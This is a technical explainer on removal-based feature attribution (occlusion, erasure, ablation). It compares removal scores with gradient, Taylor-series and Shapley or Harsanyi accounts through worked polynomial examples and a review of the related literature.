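# Attribution by removing one feature at a time: how it relates to gradients and to feature interactions

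## Scoring a feature by taking it away

Feature attribution methods explain one particular output of a machine learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to the output. People use the scores mainly to check what a model relied on. For example, a network that labels a patient "healthy" may have used the relevant clinical measurements, or it may have used something that only happens to go along with good health in the training data. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a user who looks at the scores can often tell which it was before acting on the prediction.

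One way to score a feature is to set it to some constant, run the model again, and record how much the output changes. Researchers have used this method, under half a dozen names, on photographs, film reviews and the internal parts of language models. It needs almost no theory, though it takes a little more to work out what the score contains and how it relates to scores from gradients or game theory.

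### Model, features and baseline

Attribution methods treat a trained model as a function f that takes an input x = (x_1, …, x_n), a list of numbers, and returns a single number f(x). Most real models return more than one number, so researchers have to choose what f(x) measures. An image classifier gives every class a score, and researchers usually pick the score of the correct class. The choice is less obvious for a language model, because its output is text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) uses the log-probability that the model would generate a given response from a given prompt, which reduces the whole response to one number.

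Each x_i is a feature, which in an image is usually a pixel. In a text, the features may be words, tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads) or single coordinates of the vectors that represent words. Features can also be internal activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. In that case f starts partway through the network, and the mathematics stays the same. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, observe that removal can explain virtually any function, including a hidden layer or any single node in a computation.

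Most models cannot run with a gap in the input. A network built for images of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, needs a value for all 50,176 pixels. Removing a feature therefore means replacing its value with one that represents "absent". This replacement value is the baseline, written b, with b_i for feature i. Zero is the most common choice, and others include a grey pixel or an average value. None is obviously right, and the choice needs a separate discussion.

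With a baseline in hand, the score of feature i under single-feature removal is

f(x) − f(x with x_i set to b_i).

All the other features keep their actual values. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means it lowered it. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, treat a positive score as evidence for a class and a negative score as evidence against it. Removing a feature with a negative score makes the classifier more certain of the class. Scoring n features takes n + 1 runs of the model, one with every feature present and one for each removal.

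### Where the practice and its names come from

Versions of the idea are older than the current wave of deep learning. Zintgraf and colleagues built on prediction difference analysis, a 2008 method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko that compares a classifier's prediction with its prediction when one feature is unknown. The 2008 method offered three ways to make a feature unknown without relying on a constant: marking it as missing, where the classifier allows that; retraining the classifier without it; or averaging the prediction over the values the feature might have taken.

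A cruder version caught on in image recognition. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car with text on it, the strongest feature map in the network's top convolutional layer responded to the text, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Removal measures a part's effect on the output, which can be smaller for a part that activates the network strongly than for one that activates it less.

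In work on language, the usual word for this became "erasure". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, set one coordinate of a word vector or one hidden unit to zero, or erased a whole word, and computed the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Many words in film reviews had negative scores, which were useful for finding errors. For example, the correct label for "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" is negative, and the network did better on this sentence without "revelatory".

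Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compared several gradient methods with a simple removal method they called Occlusion-1. They adapted the grey-patch procedure by shrinking the patch to one feature and fixing the baseline at zero. Patch size matters because a larger patch removes hundreds of pixels together. The paper shows that the heat map for a single photograph changes a good deal with patch size, and that only the bigger patches make it focus on the main subject.

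The method has other names in other fields. People who study how a prompt affects a language model's response call it "leave-one-out", and Liaw and colleagues trace their version to the erasure work. Researchers who study the internal workings of networks call it "ablation". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of the small sub-networks that seem to carry out particular tasks in language models, uses zero ablation, which sets a component's output activation to zero, and acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. Activation patching, a closely related method, replaces an activation with the value it had when the model ran on a different, matched input. That value is fixed once the second run is over, so the score is still one subtraction.

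Covert and colleagues collected 26 of these methods as "removal-based explanations". They describe each method by how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines, and how it turns the results into scores. Single-feature removal is one option for the last of these choices. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), a method with a confusingly similar name that some authors also call feature ablation, uses the same option. LOCO trains a new model without the feature and compares the two models' performance.

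Removing a feature from a trained model can give very different results from retraining without it. Li and colleagues found that coordinate 31 of a popular set of 50-dimensional word vectors dominated the removal scores on almost every task. When they deleted it and retrained, coordinate 26 became dominant instead. They then deleted both and retrained again, and performance did not drop. So the trained network depended heavily on a coordinate that the task did not require. From here on, single-feature removal means removing a feature without retraining, so its scores describe only that trained model.

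### Derivatives and Taylor terms

The main alternative to running the model again is to measure how steeply the output changes at the input. The partial derivative of f with respect to a feature, written ∂f/∂x_i, is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all partial derivatives.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between a rate and a contribution with two investments. The capital after ten years is C = 1.05·x_1 + 10·x_2, where x_1 and x_2 are the amounts invested. The partial derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds far more to C in the second investment. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, removing the first lowers C by $105,000, while removing the second lowers it by only $10,000. The derivative ranks the second investment higher and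 removal ranks the first higher. Both rankings are correct, because the derivative measures the return on each extra dollar and removal measures the investment's total contribution. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives a contribution score known as gradient × input, which here equals the removal score exactly.

It works so neatly because the formula is linear: each investment pays at a fixed rate, whatever its size and whatever the other one is doing. Neural networks are not like that. A Taylor series is the standard way to write down how a function departs from a straight line. It rebuilds the function from its derivatives at one chosen place, the expansion point. For two features u and v, with (0,0) as the expansion point, it begins

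f(u,v) = f(0,0) + f_u·u + f_v·v + ½·f_uu·u² + f_uv·uv + ½·f_vv·v² + …

Here f_u is the partial derivative with respect to u at (0,0), f_uu is the second derivative with respect to u, and f_uv is the mixed derivative, taken once with respect to each variable. If the expansion is around another baseline, u − b_u and v − b_v replace u and v. The order of a term is the sum of its powers, so u² and uv both have order two.

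Three kinds of term matter for attribution, and the small function 2u + u² + 3u²v has all of them:

- A **first-order term** is one first derivative times the change in that feature. Here it is 2u.
- A **pure term** contains only one feature, at any order. Both 2u and u² are pure.
- A **mixed term** contains two or more features. Here it is 3u²v, which has order three.

*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls pure terms "independent" and mixed terms "interactive". *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a mixed term. A face-recognition network might contain a term that multiplies the square of an "eye" feature by a "nose" feature and a "mouth" feature, each measured from its baseline. Setting any one of the three to its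 baseline makes the whole term zero, even if the other two are still present, so a mixed term behaves like a logical AND.

The terms also depend on the expansion point. Around 0, the function u² has only a second-order term. Around 1, it expands to 1 + 2(u − 1) + (u − 1)², which includes a first-order term. The 2021 paper expands around the input and the 2023 paper around the baseline, so their first-order terms are different quantities.

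The series is finite and exact for a polynomial, but for a network it generally has to be cut off at some order, which leaves an error. Networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, have a further problem. The ReLU has a kink at zero, so the derivatives that the series needs do not exist there. Both papers deal with this by pointing to softplus, a smooth approximation of the ReLU. That is reasonable for understanding what an attribution method does, but it does not prove the result for the original network.

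### An example with a surplus

One function is enough to show where the methods part company:

f(u,v) = 2u + u² + v + 3u²v.

The input is (1,1) and the baseline is (0,0). There are two features, so there are only four ways to keep or remove them.

| Features present | Point | Output |
|---|---|---|
| u and v | (1,1) | 7 |
| u only | (1,0) | 3 |
| v only | (0,1) | 1 |
| neither | (0,0) | 0 |

Suppose a model outputs 7 with features u and v present and 0 with both removed. Removing only u lowers the output to 1, so u scores 6. Removing only v lowers it to 3, so v scores 4. The scores add up to 10, which is 3 more than the output. The extra 3 comes from the interaction between u and v, which is counted in both scores.

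The removal scores for the investments, $105,000 and $10,000, did sum to the total capital of $115,000. Scores that sum to f(x) − f(b) have a property called completeness, which much of the attribution literature considers desirable. Single-feature removal scores have this property for linear models but may not for other models. The scores for u and v are still calculated correctly, since the output falls by 6 without u and by 4 without v. Both scores include the one mixed term, 3u²v, which is worth 3 at this input.

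Researchers have responded to scores like these in four ways. Some accept the scores as they are, because each exactly measures what one removal does to the model and was never meant to add up with the others. Others estimate the scores from the gradient. One such method, attribution patching, replaces many separate runs with a single backward pass, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes it as the common substitute for activation patching in language models. A third group divides the features' joint effect among the features involved, most often by the Shapley value, which averages a feature's removal effect over all the orders in which features could be added and so makes the scores sum to 7. A fourth group reports the joint effect as a separate number, alongside what u and v each do alone.

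## What a single removal contains

In the example, part of u's score of 6 comes from u alone, and part seems to come from 3u²v, which also depends on v. In 2021, Deng and colleagues classed single-feature removal as a method "without interaction", whose score contains no mixed terms. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proved that the score contains the full value of every mixed term involving the feature. Both theorems hold because they describe the same score with Taylor series about different points, and a mixed term at one point is not the same quantity as a mixed term at the other.

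### One score, three expansions

Scoring u by removal requires running the model on two inputs, the original (1,1) and the occluded input (0,1), which has u set to zero. The full baseline (0,0) is a third natural place to take derivatives, although scoring u doesn't involve running the model there.

Start at the input. Only u moves, from 1 to 0, so the only derivatives that matter are those with respect to u. The first is f_u = 2 + 2u + 6uv, which equals 10 at (1,1). The second is f_uu = 2 + 6v, which equals 8. All higher ones are zero. The step in u is −1, so

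f(0,1) = 7 + 10·(−1) + ½·8·(−1)² = 7 − 10 + 4 = 1.

The score is the drop in output, 7 − 1 = 6, which is the sum of two pure terms, 10 and −4. Gradient × input would assign 10 to u, and the −4 corrects for the slope, which falls from 10 to 2 as u shrinks.

The expansion can also start at the occluded input, (0,1), and step up to the original input. At (0,1) the first derivative is 2 and the second is still 8, so the step adds 2 + 4. These terms are also pure, but the first-order term is 2 instead of 10.

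The polynomial 2u + u² + v + 3u²v is already its Taylor series about the full baseline, (0,0). At the input, its terms equal 2, 1, 1 and 3. Occluding u leaves only the term v. Subtracting the occluded output from the original therefore gives 2 + 1 + 3, where the 3 comes from the mixed term 3u²v.

| Expansion point | First-order term | Second-order pure term | Mixed term | Score of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
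| Input (1,1) | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Occluded input (0,1) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Full baseline (0,0) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

### The general form

Let x′ be the occluded input, which is x with x_i set to b_i, and let d = x_i − b_i. Let ∂_i f, ∂_i² f and so on be the first, second and higher derivatives of f with respect to feature i. We assume for now that f equals its Taylor series over the whole step between x′ and x. The removal score then has three forms.

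About the input:

f(x) − f(x′) = ∂_i f(x)·d − ½·∂_i² f(x)·d² + ⅙·∂_i³ f(x)·d³ − …

About the occluded input:

f(x) − f(x′) = ∂_i f(x′)·d + ½·∂_i² f(x′)·d² + ⅙·∂_i³ f(x′)·d³ + …

About the full baseline:

f(x) − f(x′) = the sum of all Taylor terms about b that contain feature i, pure and mixed.

The first two have the same proof. Each Taylor term contains the product of the steps in its features, and x and x′ differ only in feature i. Any term that involves another feature j therefore has a factor x_j − x_j = 0, so only terms in i alone remain. In the expansion about the input, the signs alternate because the step is −d.

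For the full baseline, we expand both f(x) and f(x′) about b and subtract the second series from the first. Terms without feature i have the same value in both series, so they cancel. Terms with feature i contain a power of b_i − b_i in the series for f(x′), so they are zero there, and their full value from the series for f(x) remains in the difference.

### How other features enter the derivatives

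The series about the input has no mixed terms, because only u changes, but v still affects the score through the derivatives. For example, removing u from the input (1,v) gives a first-order term of 4 + 6v and a second-order term of −(1 + 3v), so the score is 3 + 3v. The series is 4 − 1 when v is 0, 10 − 4 when v is 1, and 16 − 7 when v is 2.

Splitting the function into its pieces shows where the interaction has gone:

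| Piece of the function | About the input | About the occluded input | About the full baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2u | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| u² | 2 − 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3u²v | 6 − 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 − 4 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 1 + 3 |

The piece 3u²v contributes 3 in total, whichever point we expand about. In the expansion about the input, it contributes 6 to the first-order term and −3 to the second-order term. In the expansion about the occluded input, it contributes 3 to the second-order term, which combines it with the 1 from u² without distinguishing the two.

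This works for any power. A baseline term that contains feature i to the power m contributes to the series about the input its own value times the binomial coefficients of m with alternating signs, which gives 2 − 1 for a square, 3 − 3 + 1 for a cube, and 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 for a fourth power. These coefficients add up to 1, so each baseline term counts exactly once in the score, regardless of the other features in it. The series about the occluded input is simpler. Its first-order term is the sum of all baseline terms that have feature i to the power one, its second-order term is the sum of all those with feature i squared, and so on.

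So the name "independent", which Deng and colleagues give to pure terms, really fits only in an expansion about the full baseline. There the other features are at their baseline values, so a pure term of u has the same size whatever v is in the actual input. In an expansion about the input, "independent" means only that one feature changes while the rest stay fixed.

### Two theorems about the same method

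The claim that removal leaves out interactions goes back to a shorter conference paper, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2020). They took the Taylor expansion about the input unless they said otherwise, and stated in Theorem 2 that Occlusion-1 attributes to a feature only its pure terms. The 2021 paper repeats this as Theorem 4, and its summary table lists Occlusion-1 under "without interaction", next to gradient × input.

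Deng and colleagues concluded from the theorem that Occlusion-1 "fails to attribute the interactive terms", which leaves a large approximation error, so it describes the network with low fidelity. They argued that nobody can classify an object by looking at each pixel in isolation, so a method that ignores interactions misses what matters most.

In 2021 the criticism was that Occlusion-1 captured too little of the interaction. In 2023, Deng and colleagues expanded about the baseline instead. Under their Theorem 3, Occlusion-1 includes all of a feature's pure terms and all of its mixed terms, and it passed their test for low approximation error. It failed a different test, "complete allocation", because it gives the whole of each joint effect to every feature involved and so counts the interaction too many times. They note the change of expansion point when describing an experiment, where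 they call the baseline the more standard choice.

The earlier theorem is true, but the conclusion about fidelity does not follow from it. A removal score is the difference between two outputs of the actual model, so it includes every interaction that affects that difference. If removing u breaks a pattern that also needs v, the output falls by the full value of the pattern. The series lacks only a term that identifies v.

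The 2021 paper also contains the opposite result. In their proof for the Shapley value, Deng and colleagues write the effect of adding feature i to a set S of other features as i's pure terms plus every mixed term that joins i to members of S. When S contains all the other features, this effect is the single-feature removal score, so the score includes every mixed term with i in it. This formula uses an expansion about the baseline, whereas Theorem 4 uses one about the input. The summary table, which lists removal under "without interaction" and the Shapley value under "with interaction", is therefore comparing series about two different points.

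A fairer reading of the "without interaction" label is that a single removal leaves out the mixed terms about the input. These terms measure how far the loss from removing several features together departs from the sum of the separate losses. In the example, the separate losses are 6 and 4, but removing both features loses 7, and the mixed terms account for the −3. A single removal can't include this correction because it changes only one feature. That limits how well single removals predict larger ones, but it doesn't show that the 6 is free of interaction.

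The 2021 paper is also inconsistent about signs, which matters when computing with its formula. It defines a feature's step as baseline minus input, but its proof for Occlusion-1 sets the step equal to x_i, which is input minus baseline. With derivatives at the input and a step of +1, the printed second-order formula gives 10 + 4 = 14 for u. With a step of −1, it gives −6, which is the change in output. The drop is therefore 6, as the alternating series above correctly gives. The error does not affect which terms appear, and the experiments in the 2020 paper presumably used the right signs, since they reproduced removal scores on a polynomial exactly.

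The two papers disagree in the same way about Occlusion-patch, which removes a block of pixels together. The 2021 paper expands about the input and finds only mixed terms between pixels inside the patch. The 2023 paper expands about the baseline and finds every joint effect that involves at least one pixel of the patch, including joint effects with pixels outside it.

### The version without derivatives

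The split into solo and joint effects does not need calculus. It can be done with nothing but the model's outputs on masked inputs, which keep some features and set the rest to their baseline values. Write x_T for the input that keeps the features in the set T. The joint effect of a set S is then

H(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} f(x_T),

where |S| is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every subset of S, including S itself and the empty set. Outputs count positively when the subset is an even number of features short of S, and negatively when it is an odd number short. For one feature and for a pair, the formula reads

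H({i}) = f(x_{i}) − f(b)

H({i,j}) = f(x_{i,j}) − f(x_{i}) − f(x_{j}) + f(b).

The pair's joint effect is what the two features contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. In the running example, H({u}) is 3, H({v}) is 1, and H({u,v}) is 7 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 3. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend or the Möbius transform.

This calculation works just as well when there is no formula to differentiate. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) presents a three-player game defined by eight numbers. Read as a model with three features, it outputs 0 with no features present. Features 1, 2 and 3 alone give 1, 2 and 4. The pair {1,2} gives 3, {1,3} gives 5, {2,3} gives 7, and all three give 8. Features 2 and 3 together produce 1 more than the 2 + 4 they produce separately, so H({2,3}) is 1. The other two pairs add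 nothing extra. For all three features, the alternating sum is 8 − 3 − 5 − 7 + 1 + 2 + 4 − 0 = 0. The model therefore has three solo effects and one joint effect.

The outputs can be rebuilt from the joint effects by simple addition:

f(x_T) = Σ_{S⊆T} H(S), with H(∅) = f(b).

This is the inclusion-exclusion principle, which Gevaert and Saeys use throughout their proofs. When the definition of H is substituted into the right-hand side, the output for each smaller subset of T appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so only f(x_T) is left. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that H is the only quantity with this property.

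The content of a removal score now takes one line to prove. Rebuild f(x) from all the sets, rebuild f(x′) from the sets without i, and subtract:

f(x) − f(x′) = Σ_{S∋i} H(S).

**The removal score of feature i is the sum of H(S) over every set S that contains i.** For u, this sum is 3 + 3 = 6. In the three-feature game, the removal scores are 1 for feature 1, 2 + 1 = 3 for feature 2, and 4 + 1 = 5 for feature 3. These match the drops from 8 to 7, 5 and 3.

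Adding feature i alone to the baseline changes the output by f(x_{i}) − f(b), which is just H({i}). Adding u alone gives 3, while removing u from the full input gives 6. Fumagalli and colleagues call the first quantity the pure effect and the second the full effect, with partial effects in between. The difference between the pure and full effects consists entirely of joint effects.

That gap can contain many effects. With 20 features, any given feature belongs to 524,288 sets, and its removal score is the sum of H over all of them. Two runs of the model are enough to compute the sum, but not to determine how much each set contributes.

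*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, makes the same point in game-theoretic terms: occlusion measures what a feature or patch contributes to the full set and ignores every other coalition. It adds that the result is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value when the features inside the patch are independent of those outside. This is correct if "independent" means that the model has no joint effects between the two groups. Statistical independence in the data is not enough when the baseline is a constant. At the input (1,1), for example, u has a removal score of 6 but a Shapley value of 4.5, however u and v are distributed.

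### Joint effects and mixed terms

In Theorem 1 of their 2023 paper, Deng and colleagues connect H to the Taylor series about the baseline. They group the terms of the series by the features each term contains, so uv, u²v and uv³ go into the group for {u,v}, while u and u² go into the group for {u}. They show that the total of each group, evaluated at the input, equals H for that set of features.

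The proof compares two ways of writing a masked output as a sum. In the series for f(x_T), every term that contains a masked feature is zero, and every other term keeps the value it had at the full input. So f(x_T) equals f(b) plus the totals of all groups contained in T. The joint effects H add up to the same outputs in the same way, and only one set of numbers can do that, so each group's total must equal its joint effect. The theorem is stated for sets of two or more features, but the argument also works for single features.

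Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same equality under the explicit condition that the Taylor series about b represents the model at the input in question.

H gives only the total for each group, and very different terms can have the same total. Suppose we add uv − u²v to the example function. The added terms sum to 1 − 1 = 0 at (1,1), and they are also zero whenever u or v is zero. None of the four outputs changes, so no joint effect or removal score changes either. But the derivative with respect to u at the input falls from 10 to 9. A removal score depends only on the model's outputs at two points, and a gradient can change while those outputs stay the same.

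The split between solo and joint effects also depends on a number that the removal itself never uses. Removing u leaves v at its actual value, so b_v plays no part in the score. But b_v decides how much of the 6 counts as u's own:

| Baseline value of v | u alone, H({u}) | Joint effect, H({u,v}) | Removal score of u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Fumagalli and colleagues' formulas for a model with one product term show the same dependence. The main effect of one feature, as they define it, includes the other feature's baseline value multiplied by the coefficient of the product.

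The first row gives the "without interaction" result again, this time without derivatives. If the baseline for v is its actual value, then v is present in every masked input, and any effect u has through its interaction with v is counted as the effect of u alone. The row with b_v = 0 gives the 2023 result. The disagreement was over which values the other features should take when we measure what u does "by itself", not over what happens when u is removed. A removal score can be computed without settling that question.

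### Where the Taylor series fails

So far the Taylor forms have rested on the assumption that the series equals the model. For real networks this can go wrong in several ways, and kinks are the most obvious. Take one ReLU unit with two inputs,

f(u,v) = max(0, u + v − 1.5),

again with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0). It outputs 0.5 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, so removing u costs 0.5.

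All three expansion points lie away from the kink, so every derivative exists at each of them, yet all three series give the wrong loss. At the input, the slope is 1 and all higher derivatives are zero, so the series gives a loss of 1. At the occluded input and at the full baseline, the function is flat, so those series give a loss of 0. Adding more terms does not help, because they are all zero. H({u}) and H({v}) are 0 and H({u,v}) is 0.5, so summing H over the sets that contain u gives the correct loss, 0.5.

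A Taylor series can also fail for a smooth function. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), has derivatives of every order everywhere, but its Taylor series about z = 0 converges only when z is within π (about 3.14) of zero. At z = 5 the true value is 0.993, but the running total of the series goes from 1.75 to −0.85 to 5.66 and keeps swinging further out. If adding a feature moves a unit's summed input by that much, a series about zero does not reliably estimate the effect.

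Softplus can be sharpened to (1/β)·ln(1 + e^(βz)), which gets closer to the ReLU as β grows. But its series about zero converges only for z within π/β of zero, so this range shrinks as the match improves. Expanding about a point further from the kink at zero does not help, because for large β the series converges only slightly past the kink. Softplus therefore does not give a usable series for the ReLU network that someone wants to explain.

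Even when the full series converges, nobody can compute all of it for a large model. The experiments in these papers stop at second order. Deng and colleagues trained three models on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and compared actual removal scores with their second-order formula. The two agreed exactly for a second-order polynomial, as they must. The average difference was 0.05% for a small fully connected network and 13.17% for a convolutional network, both with sigmoid units. Removing larger patches raised the convolutional network's difference to 21.22% (two by two pixels) and 35.93% (four by four pixels).

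These percentages make the errors look smaller than they are because they are ratios of squared lengths, so 13.17% corresponds to scores that are off by about 36% of their size. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing higher-order terms, and their other measurements support this explanation. Relative to the change in output, the second-order series was off by an average of 0.084 on the fully connected network and 0.420 on the convolutional one.

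In the 2023 version of the test, Deng and colleagues expanded about the baseline and reported an error of 2.46% for Occlusion-1 on a fully connected sigmoid network, but they had made the baseline by adding random noise to the input. The accuracy of a second-order series depends on the distance between the input and the baseline, and a noisy copy of an image may be much closer to the original than a black image is. They also left out ReLU networks, because the jumps in those networks' gradients could have introduced large measurement errors. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the algebra is right for smooth models, but they provide little evidence about whether a short Taylor series can describe removing a feature from a typical image classifier.

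None of this affects the statement in terms of H, which is arithmetic on a finite list of outputs. It holds for ReLU networks, for decision trees, whose outputs jump between values, and for text models whose features are whole words that cannot change by a tiny amount. It requires only a model that runs on masked inputs, though whether the outputs on those inputs are meaningful depends on the baseline. Listing every H(S) is as impractical as listing every Taylor term, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, but computing a removal score does not require the list.

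### Why the scores sum to 10

The surplus of 3 in the example is H({u,v}), which is part of u's score (3 + 3) and of v's (1 + 3). In general, a set with |S| members has its joint effect in |S| different scores, so

sum of all removal scores = Σ_S |S|·H(S),

whereas f(x) − f(b) is the sum of H(S) over all non-empty sets, with each counted once.

Larger groups of interacting features inflate the total more. Deng and colleagues use a toy model that recognises a study room by the formula 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each feature is 1 if the object is in the scene and 0 if not. With all three present, the output is 5. Removing the book lowers the output by 5, and removing either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. These scores add up to 9 because the joint effect of 2 is counted three times, once for each object. Methods that divide joint effects would instead give each object a share of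 the 2.

Scores can also add up to less than the output. The function u + v − uv outputs 1 when u, v, or both are present. The solo effects are each 1, and the joint effect is −1. Removing either feature while the other is present changes nothing, so both features score 0 although together they account for the whole output.

In a model with both kinds of joint effect, the scores can sum to exactly f(x) − f(b) because the surplus from one group of features cancels the shortfall from another. So although a mismatch like 10 against 7 proves that features interact, they may also interact when the totals match.

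## The case for measuring the removal itself

People who defend single-feature removal see no problem with scores of 6 and 4 for an output of 7. Each score comes from an experiment on the model and measures how much lower the output is when one feature is removed and everything else is kept. The scores for different features don't need to add up to the output.

Covert and colleagues point out that people also reason about causes in general by removal, imagining an event away to judge its influence on an outcome. Psychologists call this a "subtractive counterfactual." Ancona and colleagues note that removal estimates a feature's effect directly, whereas scores from a backward pass through the network are hard to relate to any actual change in the output.

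Removal also needs only forward runs of the model, whereas gradient methods need its parameters, according to the review *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022). Someone outside the company that owns a model can therefore score its input features, as long as the company's service returns a number such as a probability.

The removal score depends only on the network's outputs, so it is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, even if their layers differ. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) calls this property implementation invariance. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation lack it because they pass scores backwards through the layers using their own propagation rules. Gradients and Shapley values have it, so it is not a reason to prefer removal to them. The paper also requires that when the input and the baseline differ in only one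 feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Removal meets this requirement because the score is then the whole difference in output.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the view some theoretical support. It considers questions about how a model behaves near one input, such as whether raising an applicant's credit score would change the predicted risk of default. Its theorem covers methods whose scores are complete and also "linear", which means that in a model with no interactions each feature's score depends only on its own part of the model. Two popular examples are SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a line from the baseline to the input. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, a user who sees only such scores cannot be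 sure of answering these questions better than by random guessing.

The proof uses the fact that complete scores must account for the output at the baseline, which usually lies far from the input. If one model rises near the input and another falls there, both can be changed farther away, without altering their behavior in the region of interest, until their scores are equal. In tests on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed about as well as random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the model at enough of the inputs in question is guaranteed to work, though it can be slow. For ten pixels, they calculate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs to detect with over 90% sensitivity whether a 5% change in the pixels moves the output by more than 1%, even if the output can never change faster than the input.

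The theorem supports running the model, which is not quite the same as supporting removal scores. Compare the one-feature models u and 3u − 2u². Both output 1 at u = 1 and 0 at u = 0, so removing u lowers the output of each by 1. But a small increase in u from 1 raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. With one feature, the removal score, the Shapley value and integrated gradients are all equal, and here they are 1 for both models, so none of them reveals this difference. A removal score is reliable for the removal performed, but it may be a poor guide to any other change.

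### Both needed, or either suffices

The main objection is that "how much does the output change if this feature is removed?" is a poor question when features interact. Two functions illustrate the objection, both with input (1,1) and baseline (0,0). The function uv outputs 1, and removing either feature lowers the output to 0, so each feature scores 1 and the scores sum to 2. In u + v − uv, the earlier example of scores that fall short of the output, either feature alone keeps the output at 1, so each scores 0 even though removing both lowers the output by 1.

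| | Both needed: uv | Either suffices: u + v − uv |
|---|---|---|
| H({u}) | 0 | 1 |
| H({v}) | 0 | 1 |
| H({u,v}) | 1 | −1 |
| Removal score of u | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Removal score of v | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |

The zeros are the more serious problem, because a user who sees them may conclude that the model uses neither feature. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper that introduced DeepLIFT, raised this objection to removal methods. Its example is a small network whose output stops changing once its two inputs add up to more than 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero at that point, so using gradients instead does not help.

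Defenders of removal reply that zero is the correct answer. The question was what the model would lose without u while v stayed in place, and it would lose nothing. Anyone who wants to know whether the model depends on the two features together can remove them together. The loss from removing a group G is

f(x) − f(x without G) = Σ H(S), over every set S that shares at least one feature with G.

Removing a group of features counts each joint effect once, however many of its features are in the group. Removing both u and v therefore gives a loss of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 for uv and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for u + v − uv. Together with the single removals, this distinguishes the two functions. The losses from removing u, v and both are 1, 1 and 1 for uv, where the model needs both features, and 0, 0 and 1 for u + v − uv, where either suffices. The Shapley value is the same for both functions, at 0.5 for each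 feature.

Removing features together works well for two features. With more, someone has to choose the groups, and 1,000 features already have 499,500 pairs. If three features are interchangeable, removing two of them doesn't reveal their effect either. One option is to search for the group. Samek and colleagues describe Meaningful Perturbation, which looks for a sparse mask that lowers the output as much as possible.

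### When a fact appears twice

Long documents often repeat themselves, so they contain many cases where either of two features suffices. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied benchmarks in which a model answers questions about reports, papers and financial filings. In one report, the share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections" appears in a chart and a sentence on page 7, and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. In one benchmark, about a fifth of the test questions they checked had a copy of a required fact outside the evidence the annotators had marked.

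They then measured how such copies affect removal. They gave four models six-page extracts that always contained a copy of the evidence, and covered the evidence with grey boxes or, for the one text-only model, replaced it with a placeholder. When they covered only the marked evidence, 76–94% of previously correct answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, 20–53% did. Depending on the model, 41–56% of the correct answers survived the loss of the marked evidence but not the loss of all copies. These figures rest on only 25 to 32 questions per model, chosen because they had copies, so they measure how badly a single removal misleads when there is a copy, not how often that happens. The measurement also had some noise, since GPT-6.1 Sol, which ran without temperature control, switched between right and wrong on 3% of control questions even though the input had not changed.

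Yuan and colleagues largely agree with the defenders of removal. They argue that a region can be sufficient for the answer but unnecessary because the document contains copies of it. It is then correct to call the region unnecessary, but wrong to conclude that the answer does not depend on the document. They therefore have a model search the document for copies and check each candidate, then remove all the copies together. This had 78% of the effect of covering every copy that the annotators had found, even though the search missed many of the pages with copies. A cruder rule, which covered every block containing the same key words or numbers, lowered survival at least as far but covered three times the area.

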